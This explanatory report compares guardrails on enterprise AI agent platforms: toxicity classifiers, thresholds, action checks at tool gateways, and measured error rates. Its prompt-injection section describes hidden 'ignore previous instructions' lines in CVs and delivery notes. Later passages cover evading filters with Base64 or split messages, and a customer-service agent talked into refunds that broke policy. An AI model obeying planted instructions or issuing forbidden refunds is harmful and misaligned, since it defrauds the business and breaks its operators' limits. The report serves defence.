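# Toxicity Filters and Action Restrictions in Enterprise AI Agent Platforms

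## How enterprise agents work and where their limits are applied

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling a company's other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, take returns, qualify sales leads and handle routine office work. Many build them on commercial platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. These platforms connect the model to company data and supply guardrails, the controls that limit what an agent may say or do. Some guardrails check text. The best known of these is the toxicity filter, which combines a classifier that scores a passage for categories such as hate, violence or sexual content with a rule for what happens at a given score. Other guardrails restrict actions by setting which operations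 the agent may perform, on whose behalf and within what limits.

Older chatbots need fewer limits because they follow a decision tree, and a message that matches no branch gets no useful answer. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the Agentforce product at Salesforce, describe an agent as picking an action from a range of possibilities and able to compose replies that nobody wrote in advance. They define reliability as giving the same result for the same input, and they concede that agents are not necessarily reliable in this sense, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

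An online shop might give its customer-service agent tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop's policy could require a human employee to approve any refund of $500 or more. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request with named inputs. For example, a call to the refund tool might include an order number and an amount of $40. Ordinary software then runs the request.

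### One request from message to reply

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. A guardrail such as a filter can score the message for abuse or signs of an attack and stop it before the model processes it.

In Agentforce, the model next matches the message to a subagent, which is a set of instructions and permitted actions for one kind of job. Salesforce called these topics until April 2026. The model picks one subagent at a time, based on their names and descriptions and the conversation so far. Kharrat and van Leuken mention a hidden subagent with no actions that handles off-topic messages, so if a customer asks a shop's agent for stock tips, the agent should have no actions to misuse. Routing narrows what the agent can do, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the model classifies the message.

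The platform then retrieves data, in this case the order record and perhaps the returns policy, subject to access rules. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* describes a bank's assistant that receives only mortgage documents when a customer asks about a mortgage, and only that customer's account when it fetches the current rate. Salesforce also surrounds the model with privacy and safety services called the Trust Layer. According to Härtfelder's article *Salesforce*, on the German technology site heise online, the Trust Layer replaces personal details with placeholders before a prompt goes to an outside model.

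Next the platform assembles a prompt from the subagent's instructions, the conversation and the list of available tools. The company can include a rule in ordinary language, such as "never refund $500 or more without approval", but the model might not follow it. Leaving a tool off the list is a coarser control. On AgentCore, AWS omits tools that a policy denies, and the builder of an Agentforce agent can hide an action until some condition holds.

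The model then chooses whether to answer, ask the customer a question or produce a tool call. Written instructions and the model's training influence that choice. A tool call is only a request, and software can stop it at a gateway on its way to the refund system. There, an external policy check can compare the tool, the user and the inputs with the company's rules before anything runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* justifies such checks on the grounds that agents may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority. Software can also hold a call for a person to decide. For example, Salesforce offers approval requests on a mobile phone for high-stakes tasks such as moving money.

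When the refund tool returns a result, the model compares it with what the customer wanted. If the job is unfinished, the cycle starts again. Salesforce built its engine on ReAct, a pattern Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which the model reasons about the problem, acts, observes the result and repeats. Refunding the kettle takes three tool calls, one to find the order, one to issue the refund and one to send the confirming email. Each pass gives the model another chance to choose badly, but the gateway can check every tool call.

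Before the agent sends its reply, Agentforce checks whether the draft rests on accurate information, follows the subagent's instructions and stays within its scope. The Trust Layer then checks the text for toxicity and signs of an attack, restores the placeholders and logs the steps. Härtfelder leaves open whether all this will work reliably in practice, since the checks for invented content are also probabilistic models, and masking works only where software recognises every sensitive detail. By the time a filter examines the final reply, the refund tool has already run, so blocking the reply does not reverse the refund.

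### A polite but forbidden refund

Another customer thanks the shop for her coffee machine, explains that her sister has just given her the same one, and politely asks the agent to refund the $740 today. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund without any employee's approval, and wishes her a pleasant weekend.

Every sentence in this exchange is courteous, so a toxicity filter correctly returns low scores for hate, violence and sexual content. The breach is in the amount field of the tool call and the lack of an approval on record, and the filter measures neither. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the filter treats text as harmful, would not help, because the filter would flag complaining customers long before it flagged a polite message like these. An action rule can ignore the tone and the story. It blocks the call because 740 exceeds the limit of 500 and no approval is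 on record.

Amla (2026), who leads the consulting arm of the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a similar case. A customer-service agent began approving refunds that violated company policy after a customer talked it into a refund and then left a glowing public review. Nobody had hacked the agent. The anecdote fits the mechanism, but it is second-hand and comes from a firm that advises companies on such controls, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

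An action rule cannot replace the toxicity filter either. A rule about refunds, for example, would not stop an agent from insulting a customer while issuing a permitted $40 refund.

Both kinds of guardrail can make two types of error. A false alarm is when a guardrail flags or blocks something acceptable, such as when a filter stops a customer who writes that the kettle "nearly killed me", or a badly set rule refuses the $40 refund. A miss is when a guardrail lets harmful text or a forbidden action through. The $740 refund doesn't count as a miss for the toxicity filter because there was no harmful text, so a shop could test its filter and find no misses without learning whether its agent issues refunds it shouldn't.

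### Probability and fixed rules

A second distinction, which applies to both text and actions, is between instructions the model interprets and behaviour fixed in code. Salesforce's *Build With Confidence*, a post for administrators, illustrates it with an agent that should apologise for late orders. A written instruction to do this takes one sentence, but the model has to work out what counts as late, whether the order is late, and how to apologise suitably. In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for fixing parts of an agent's behaviour in code, the script checks whether the order is late and stores the answer as true or false, so the model only has to word the apology.

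The single sentence only makes the right behaviour more likely, while the scripted check is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. In its guide for software architects, Salesforce treats a prompt line telling the model to "always run" an action as a suggestion, and the equivalent command in the script as code. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

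| | Works by probability | Same answer to the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about text | A toxicity filter scores the reply for hate or violence | A list of banned phrases blocks any message that contains one |
| Rule about actions | A written instruction tells the model not to refund $500 or more without approval | An external policy check refuses the refund call unless an approval exists |

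The toxicity filter's score is an estimate learned from examples, and a small change of wording can lower a harmful sentence's score below the threshold. The filter still fits its table cell a little awkwardly, since the classifier may well return the same score for the same sentence twice.

A rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong. AgentCore customers write their checks in a language called Cedar. In AWS's guide to the language, *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it permits only amounts under $500. The check therefore wrongly rejects every refund of exactly $500.

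### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The text may come from the person typing or from material the agent retrieves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. In the shop, an attacker could plant a similar line in an order's delivery note. The agent retrieves the note as data, but the model may follow the planted line.

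David C attributes prompt injection to the way language models work. Programmers prevented SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. They can't enforce that separation in a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in the prompt. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to prioritize its real instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop prompt injection completely.

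David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He considers an attack on an unprotected agent as bad as handing the attacker its tools. If the shop's gateway refuses every unapproved refund of $500 or more, a planted instruction to refund $740 fails however it is worded, but one for $499 might still succeed. The rule limits the size of each fraudulent refund but does not make the model any harder to fool.

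### Who writes the rules

The vendor, the customer's administrator and the agent's builder each write some of the limits on an agent.

Salesforce's general Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers to use the platform for spam or phishing. In August 2023, the company announced an AI Acceptable Use Policy, which adds terms for AI (Salesforce, 2023). According to *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*, a Salesforce training unit for customers, this policy forbids the use of AI to make legal or other important decisions unless a human makes the final one. The version dated August 2025 also covers third-party AI products that work with Salesforce's services. Model containment policies are operational rules for the models themselves and can limit the types of data a model may access. The two acceptable-use policies set out what customers may do, but they do not by themselves stop a tool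 call. A general vendor policy also would not contain the shop's $500 limit, which is the shop's own rule.

People inside the company set that limit. An administrator configures the platform for the whole organisation and, according to Salesforce, controls the customised guardrails, typically with sign-off from the company's leadership. Microsoft divides the work more visibly between administrators and makers, its term for the people who build agents. Copilot Studio administrators set data policies that govern which features and capabilities agents may use, and they can block the publishing of agents that use generative AI. Makers configure individual agents and can, for instance, have a tool run with the user's own credentials. They see a warning before publication if someone has changed the security defaults.

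The builder of an Agentforce agent selects its actions and writes its instructions, usually in sentences that begin with "Always" or "Never". The builder can write the $500 rule into these instructions, or an administrator or compliance officer can put it into a check at the gateway, where it stays in force when the builder later rewrites the agent.

Some limits are applied outside the software. Salesforce's training unit *Define the Agent Guardrails* uses the example of a resort company, Coral Cloud, whose AI council requires a safety review of every new AI project. Such a review can catch a missing refund rule before launch, but it cannot block a refund once the agent is running.

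### From text checks to action checks, 2023 to 2026

Salesforce (2023) announced the Trust Layer, then called the Einstein GPT Trust Layer, on 12 June 2023 and planned to make it generally available that month. Opus Research listed its services as secure data retrieval, grounding of answers in context, toxicity detection, masking of personal data, a promise not to retain prompts, and auditing. These services all concern text and data, which suited the products of the time because they drafted sales emails, chat replies and case summaries.

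Salesforce has told architects that in the earlier Agentforce, the model made every decision in real time, from interpreting the request to selecting the action. Small changes in the input, the prompt or the model version produced different actions for the same request. A workflow could pass its tests and then behave differently in production, and auditors had no fixed path to inspect. The rebuilt Agentforce, generally available since February 2026, uses what Salesforce calls hybrid reasoning: it runs fixed steps as code and calls the model where a step needs judgement or natural language.

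A vendor has reason to make its old version look worse than the one it now sells. Still, heise online's *Salesforce Agentforce 360* also names unpredictability as one of the biggest problems with language models in companies, and Salesforce's *Winning the Agentic Era* acknowledges that such shortcomings had often limited business agents to simple questions and low-stakes work. Agents made with Salesforce's original builder kept working as before after the new release, and the company set no date for retiring that builder.

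Amazon placed its checks at the gateway and previewed them at its re:Invent conference in December 2025. Until then, customers who wanted fine control over who could use which tool had to write a separate function, as 神野 (2025) noted on the developer site of the Japanese company Classmethod. The feature became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that the rules sit outside the agent's code, so security, compliance and operations teams can write them without changing the agent.

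## How toxicity filters score text and what happens next

The toxicity filter in Salesforce's Trust Layer combines a rule-based profanity list with a model built on DistilBERT, a small language model that developers use to classify text. Salesforce says it trained this model on a legally approved set of more than 2.3 million texts. The filter supports English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese.

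A word list is quick and predictable, but it finds only the words on it. The model has to catch everything else, such as a threat in ordinary language. For each text, the filter produces a score from 0 to 1 in six categories, and a higher score means a greater risk of harm. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard*, a post from the company's AI research group, defines the categories roughly as follows:

- **Hate:** content that expresses or incites hatred based on traits such as race, gender, religion, disability or caste.
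- **Identity:** negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity.
- **Violence:** content that promotes violence or celebrates other people's suffering.
- **Physical harm:** unsafe advice, or content that encourages or depicts self-harm.
- **Sexual:** content meant to arouse, or to promote sexual services, but not sex education.
- **Profanity:** swear words and obscene language.

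A filter's categories affect what it can report. Salesforce's filter, unlike Amazon's equivalent, has no separate category for insults, such as the shop's agent telling a customer that only a fool would boil a kettle dry.

The software that requested the text receives a true-or-false flag called isDetected along with the scores. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, a guide for developers, "true" indicates high confidence that the text is toxic. "False" means only that the model detected no toxicity, which doesn't establish that the text is safe. The guide gives no numerical threshold for the flag. It also warns that the filter has trouble with regional expressions and tells developers to specify the user's language and region.

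### From a sentence to a score

When a customer writes that the kettle "nearly killed me", software first splits the message into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The standard version of DistilBERT uses 768 numbers per token. Its six layers then adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "killed" gets different numbers in "nearly killed me" than in "I killed the background process". After the last layer, one list of 768 numbers represents the whole message.

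The usual last step is a small calculation for each category. The classifier multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight for that category, then adds the results and a constant. The total, z, can be any positive or negative number, so a formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of about 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Because each category has its own weights, one message can score high in several categories or in none.

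The weights come from training. Developers collect texts with labels such as "violent" or "not violent", run the model on them, and adjust the weights whenever the score is far from the label. After many rounds, texts that resemble the violent examples score close to 1. In *SFR-Guard*, Salesforce says its training data included public datasets, anonymised records of its employees' use, artificial examples and machine translations. Its own annotators and other language models supplied the detailed category labels. A classifier trained this way reproduces the labellers' judgements, and machine translation may miss slang insults a native speaker would use.

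A toxicity score represents a percentage only if someone has compared the scores with real outcomes and found that they match. In that case, a score of 0.8 means that four out of five such texts are harmful.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. If the kettle complaint scores 0.35 for violence, it passes at a threshold of 0.5 but causes a false alarm at 0.3. The next section covers measurements of how often real filters make such errors.

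Long texts are also harder to score because models like DistilBERT usually process only 512 or 1,024 tokens at a time. Salesforce had to split longer inputs into pieces, score each piece and combine the results. The model can therefore miss a threat on page four that is clear only in light of a sentence on page one.

### Whether Salesforce still uses DistilBERT

Salesforce's description of the DistilBERT filter is undated, and the company has since built other models. *SFR-Guard* describes two generations. The first consists of classifiers, such as DistilBERT, that give a yes-or-no answer. For the second, the researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a small general-purpose language model, to write its verdict in words. One such model checks for both toxicity and prompt injection and can read about 128,000 tokens at once, so long documents don't have to be split.

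The newer models can also grade severity, with 1 or 2 for mild and unintentional violations and 4 or 5 for egregious ones. Salesforce's researchers report that the retrained Phi-3-mini outperformed the earlier classifiers. They say some models from the family run in the Trust Layer, but they don't say which.

The output that developers receive has barely changed: Salesforce's current developer guide still describes category scores from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag. The model that produces the scores may or may not still be DistilBERT, so a company that wants to rely on an accuracy test of the filter should ask Salesforce which model the test covered.

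### Categories, scales and settings compared

Other vendors' filters work similarly. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails filters a language model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses Azure AI Content Safety. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for applications on Google's cloud or any other.

Toxicity filters' scores do not all measure the same thing. Some measure confidence, or how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category, while others measure severity, or how bad the text is. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes between the two for the company's Gemini models, which have a separate score for each. A filter that blocks by confidence alone can stop a mild swear word, which is almost certainly profanity but does little damage, and let through a veiled threat, which can be very serious but hard to recognise.

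| | Salesforce Trust Layer | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Hate, identity, violence, physical harm, sexual, profanity | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| What the scale measures | Likelihood, from 0 to 1 | Confidence: none, low, medium, high | Severity: safe, low, medium, high | Confidence: low, medium, high |
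| Customer's settings | Own rules and reports based on the scores | None, Low, Medium or High for each category | Five positions for an agent, three for a single prompt | High, Medium and above, or Low and above |
| Default or suggested start | Scores every response | Medium for harmful content, High for prompt attacks | High for an agent | High for hate speech and harassment |
| Strictest setting | No single setting | High | Highest | Low and above |

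"High" has opposite effects in Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Model Armor. In Bedrock, it refers to the strength of the filter. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a High filter blocks content classified as harmful with even low confidence, while a Low filter blocks only content classified as harmful with the highest confidence. In Model Armor, "High" refers to the confidence required to flag a text, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes this setting as flagging only near-certain violations. A company that copied its "High" settings from Bedrock to Model Armor would switch from the strictest filter to the most permissive one.

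Salesforce's labels are easy to misread in a similar way. The description of the DistilBERT filter mentions an "overall safety score" but does not say whether 1 is good or bad. Salesforce's training unit *Follow the Response Journey* calls the overall number a toxicity score, with 1 the most toxic. It is therefore worth testing a plainly harmless sentence before building an alert on the overall number. Bedrock also has a check where a high score is good, which measures whether a reply is grounded in the source material. This check acts when the score falls below the threshold, according to the *Guardrail Policy Reference* from Redpanda, a data company whose agent platform uses Bedrock's filters.

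On Azure, a higher number always means more harm. *Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's developer documentation, gives the severity scale as 0 to 7. Microsoft uses the four named levels in the table and, according to its guide to the model catalogue, filters text at medium severity and above by default for many models on Azure. Microsoft's *Mission 06*, a course for Copilot Studio makers, lists different categories, such as "unprofessional content" and "threatening language". These names seem to be adapted for the course's example, a hiring agent.

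Copilot Studio has separate moderation settings for agents and prompts, which are easy to confuse. *Control 1.27*, part of a governance guide for financial firms whose compilers last checked the screens in May 2026, describes five levels for the whole agent, from Lowest to Highest, and three for individual prompts. Makers can also set moderation for a particular topic, and Microsoft says that this overrides the agent's setting. An administrator who looks only at the agent's setting could therefore see "High" while one topic runs under a looser setting. A Microsoft customer notice, reposted by the IT company itelio, says that lower prompt moderation raises the risk of harmful replies, while higher moderation may result in fewer replies.

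The defaults for Bedrock come from *Policy*, a reference page by Turbot, which sells cloud-management software. Turbot says its own defaults copy those in the AWS console. For Model Armor, Google recommends starting with High for hate speech and harassment. It advises against Low and above for general content because that setting blocks too much harmless text.

### What follows a detection

A score has no effect until software or a person acts on it. The mildest response is to keep a record. Salesforce stores the scores in Data 360, its data platform, where administrators can build reports on them. Its audit trail also keeps the prompt and the model's original response. Bedrock can record a match without intervening, as can Google's Model Armor in its "inspect only" mode. Google advises customers to start in this mode, look at what the filter would have blocked, and turn on blocking later.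 The mode is useful only if the customer also turns on Google's logging service.

A warning is the next step up. In *SFR-Guard*, Salesforce describes an employee who asks for a kitchen-appliance advertisement aimed only at women. The request reinforces a stereotype, probably without malice, so the researchers consider a warning sufficient. If a request is full of deliberate hatred towards a gender, they recommend blocking it and perhaps sending it to a person who can investigate abuse. Treating the two requests differently requires a filter that grades severity instead of returning only yes or no.

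When Bedrock blocks a message, it returns a notice that the customer wrote in advance instead. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* specifies separate fields for detection and blocking in Bedrock's report on each filter. An auditor should read both, because a long list of detections could come from a filter that blocked nothing. Some vendors offer finer control over the cut-off. On Automation Anywhere, a platform for automating office work, customers choose which levels of toxicity to block, and the strictest option covers even subtle insults.

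Model Armor returns a verdict, and the service that called it has to block the text. If a developer connects Model Armor but forgets to act on its verdict, flagged text still gets through.

A platform can also replace the blocked text. When Copilot Studio filters a message, it raises a ContentFiltered error, and the customer gets no answer from the model. The agent's maker can replace the error with a polite sentence. *Toxicity Shield Overview & Configuration* describes an add-on from Language IO, a translation software company, for human support staff who use Salesforce's chat. The add-on proposes a cleaner version of a message, and the employee can accept, edit or discard it.

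Handing the conversation to a person usually requires a separate step. Microsoft's course distinguishes moderation, which silently prevents a harmful reply, from escalation, which passes the conversation and its context to a human employee. If the filter stops the angry kettle customer's message and the agent's maker hasn't built an escalation, he may see only a request to keep the conversation appropriate and get no help with his broken kettle.

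### Whether Salesforce blocks or only flags

The evidence on Salesforce is mixed. In its Agentforce training material, Salesforce says that the Trust Layer detects and flags potentially harmful responses, but it does not mention blocking them. *Follow the Response Journey* says that the score is returned with the response to the application that requested it. That unit carries a warning that some of the functions it covers are unreleased, but the developer guide also describes a score and a flag that customers can use to take their own "policy actions".

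According to Härtfelder, the Trust Layer restores a customer's personal details only after the response passes the toxicity check. The Trust Layer would therefore either block a failed response or deliver it with placeholders in place of those details. However, Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* says that the company currently disables this masking for agents, so an agent's reply may have no placeholders to replace.

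Salesforce's documentation suggests that the filter flags toxic text rather than blocking it, and the documentation is better evidence of how the product works than a press summary. A company should assume that a toxic reply can reach its customer unless the company has added a step that checks the flag and stops the message.

The design makes more sense for the Trust Layer's first products, because an employee could read each draft before sending it. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* still recommends that a person check most responses, and it says customers are responsible for what they send. When an agent answers shoppers overnight, no employee reads its drafts, so the flag may go unread until someone opens a report.

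### Whether the filter reads the customer's message too

Bedrock, Copilot Studio and Model Armor can all screen both the customer's message and the model's reply. Bedrock lets companies set a different filter strength for each, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Its prompt-attack category applies only to input. Google recommends separate configurations for messages and replies because they carry different risks. A customer might send an attack or a credit-card number, while the model might leak data or write something offensive.

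It also makes sense to set toxicity filters differently for input and output. The shop may want to hear from a customer who swears about a broken kettle, but it would not want its agent to swear back. It could therefore use a loose input filter and a strict output filter.

Salesforce scans responses by default, but whether it scans prompts is less clear. *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* says that toxicity detection covers both, while the developer guide mentions automatic scoring only for text that the model generates. Jessop (2025), who works with Salesforce systems at Amazon, reconciles the two in a trade magazine column, *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now*. She writes that prompt detection was in beta and an administrator had to turn it on. Her account is more than a year old, so an administrator should check the Trust Layer's settings before assuming that it scores incoming messages.

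Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no history, so it can miss a threat that a customer spreads over three messages if each looks harmless by itself. It also doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary words into strings of letters and digits. A language model may be able to decode the same string and respond to a message that the filter checked only in its encoded form.

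### What a customer may switch off

AWS customers can turn off any Bedrock filter category by setting it to None. Google's Model Armor has one filter that customers cannot turn off, for child sexual abuse material. For Gemini models, Google Cloud says that some filters always block prohibited content, while the adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default. A company that builds on Gemini and never changes these settings would have no adjustable content filters active, although the model's training would still make it refuse some requests.

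In Copilot Studio, makers can lower an agent's moderation level to Lowest. *Control 1.27* advises financial firms to require High for customer-facing agents and to forbid Low for any topic, but firms have to enforce these recommendations themselves.

Microsoft lets users turn off "harmful content protection" in Copilot Chat, its assistant for employees, and in Microsoft's agents. The setting is meant for investigators, police officers, lawyers and content moderators, who sometimes need an AI system to summarise violent or hateful material that the filter would block. An administrator must first give a user permission. The user can then turn the protection off for a single conversation, but cannot turn it back on during that conversation. The next conversation starts with the protection on. Defences against prompt injection stay active throughout, and the setting does not affect images.

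This switch probably doesn't apply to a customer-service agent that a company builds in Copilot Studio. The administrator's policy text in Topedia's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot* limits the setting to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Microsoft's help page also mentions agents, but both describe tools for employees.

Jessop writes that Salesforce customers cannot turn off the scan of responses. Salesforce states in its developer guide that scoring happens automatically "by default", but many defaults can be changed, so this neither confirms her claim nor rules it out. Her column is the only support for the claim, and a buyer who depends on it should get it in writing from Salesforce. Even if she is right, a mandatory scan might only flag text without blocking it.

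### Filters that read a company's own policy

Standard categories can't cover everything a company wants its agent to avoid saying. The shop may not want its agent to discuss a competitor's kettles or give legal advice, though neither is toxic. Bedrock's "denied topics" let a customer describe a forbidden subject in up to 1,000 characters and add up to five examples. The filter matches text to the description by meaning, so it can catch paraphrases and misspellings. Redpanda advises customers to keep negations out of the description, so "legal advice, except about returns" would be a poor definition. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a feature, still in preview, that lets customers train a classifier on their own categories.

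A more flexible method is to give a second language model the message and the company's written policy, and ask whether the message breaks it. The policy can run to several pages, with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples. The model returns a verdict and often a reason. When the shop changes its rule about competitors, it edits the policy and needs no new training data. OpenAI released an open-weight model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025.

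Salesforce's second-generation filter is also a language model that writes its verdict in words, but Salesforce trained its own categories into the model instead of supplying them in the prompt, as a company would with a policy-reading model. Supplying them in the prompt is more flexible, but Salesforce's researchers got unsatisfactory results when they only gave Phi-3-mini instructions. The model improved only after they trained it on examples from their own field. Phi-3-mini is small and old by 2026 standards, so a newer model might need less training, but a company should still test one on its own messages before trusting it.

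Policy-reading models are more flexible than classifiers but also slower. A classifier like DistilBERT processes a short message once and produces all its scores together. A policy-reading model must process both the policy and the message, then write its answer one token at a time. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning before the verdict takes about 200 further steps, each dependent on the last. A shop that checks both the customer's message and the agent's reply incurs this delay twice per exchange. It can save time by running a fast classifier on everything and sending only doubtful messages to the slower model, but then messages the classifier wrongly passes never reach the slower model.

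Consistency is harder to achieve. A language model's answers vary, so the same message might pass one day and fail the next. Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always choose its most probable next token, but they can't remove the ambiguity in the policy. Suppose the policy forbids the agent to "disparage competitors", and the agent writes that a rival's kettle is cheaper but has a shorter warranty. Two employees could reasonably disagree about whether that breaks the policy. The model's verdict may then depend on small details of the policy's wording, and an edit meant to fix one case can change the result in others.

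The written reasons help people check such verdicts, but they don't always show how the filter reached them. Salesforce has a separate, larger model explain its filter's decisions afterward, using the message and the verdict as input. Its annotators found these explanations useful for checking decisions on long texts. However, an explanation written this way gives a plausible reason the message might break the rules, and the verdict may have been based on something else.

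A policy-reading model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it receives the policy and the suspect message in one prompt. A customer could add a line saying that a supervisor has already approved the message under the policy, and the model might follow that line as an instruction. DistilBERT may misjudge the line too, but it can only return scores.

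## How often toxicity filters are wrong

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a filter flags, so a filter with 90% recall misses 10% of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and it depends on both the filter and how common harmful text is.

Suppose a large retailer's agent sends 100,000 replies a day, of which 100 are toxic. Its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, so it catches 90 toxic replies and misses 10. The other 99,900 replies are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999. Its precision is therefore:

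90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083

Only about 8% of the filter's flags are correct, even though it classifies 99% of all replies correctly. The 99% figure means little because only 0.1% of replies are toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the platform does with flagged answers. If it only logs them, an employee needs about nine hours a day to review all 1,089 at 30 seconds each. If it blocks them, 999 customers a day don't receive a harmless answer.

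Salesforce warns that a negative result doesn't rule out toxicity. Here, 98,911 replies pass the filter and reach customers every day, and 10 of them are toxic, or about one in 9,900. A pass is therefore good evidence that any single reply isn't toxic, but it doesn't keep every toxic reply from customers.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more toxic replies and causes more false alarms. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical when toxic text is rare.

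| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Toxic replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Low | 97% | 3% | 97 | 2,997 | 3% |

The low threshold catches seven more toxic replies than the middle one but also flags 1,998 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to insult a customer than to withhold an answer.

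Nvidia's Aegis-Guard comes in two versions that differ in a similar way. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the Defensive version treats borderline content as unsafe, while the Permissive version treats it as safe to avoid blocking too much. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on artificial texts that broke real organisations' policies. On financial texts, the Permissive version caught 32% of the violations and the Defensive version 61%. On legal texts, the figures were 16% and 36%.

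### Commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets of English text, each split evenly between hateful and harmless examples. The table gives their results for two of these datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments with openly hateful language, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes.

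| Service | Civil Comments: false alarms | Civil Comments: misses | SBIC: false alarms | SBIC: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

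Google's service caught almost all of the harmful comments in Civil Comments, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged few harmless comments in that dataset, which Jigsaw itself published. But it missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC.

Amazon's results on Civil Comments are the best in the table, and about 92% of its flags on this evenly split dataset were right. If it made errors at the same rates on the retailer's 100,000 replies, it would catch 92 toxic replies and wrongly flag about 7,500 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.2%. Routine messages about deliveries are probably easier to judge than arguments in a comment section, so the real false-alarm rate could be much lower, but the audit can't show by how much.

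Some errors come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written statements about minorities, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 83%, meaning it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

These results are more than two years old and don't cover Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety or Model Armor, the filters companies would more likely use with an agent today.

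In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), all from the AI-testing company Giskard, tested Azure AI Content Safety and other filters on 68 publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved, and on a corrected version they wrote of each. Azure, with its separate prompt-injection detector also switched on, flagged 33 of the failures and one corrected version. OpenAI's service caught eight failures and Perspective caught seven, and neither flagged any corrected versions. LLM Guard, which combines several models and simpler checks, caught 52 failures but also flagged 35 corrected versions.

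The paper's results table lists a 40% false positive rate for LLM Guard, but that is the share of its flags that were wrong. Its false-alarm rate, as defined here, is 35 out of 68, or 51%. Buyers comparing such figures need to know what each one was divided by.

More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which toxicity filters are not designed to recognise. The low catch rates are therefore better evidence of how few chatbot failures such filters would have stopped than of how well they detect toxicity. Le Jeune and colleagues caution that the collection is too small to be a quantitative benchmark.

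GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, caught 61 of the 68 failures and raised five false alarms when the researchers gave it the whole conversation and a list of hazards. This supports giving models a company's own policy, although the researchers had derived the list from the same kind of incidents they tested it on.

### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and several general-purpose models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful.

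| Model | Type | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | General | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | General | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |

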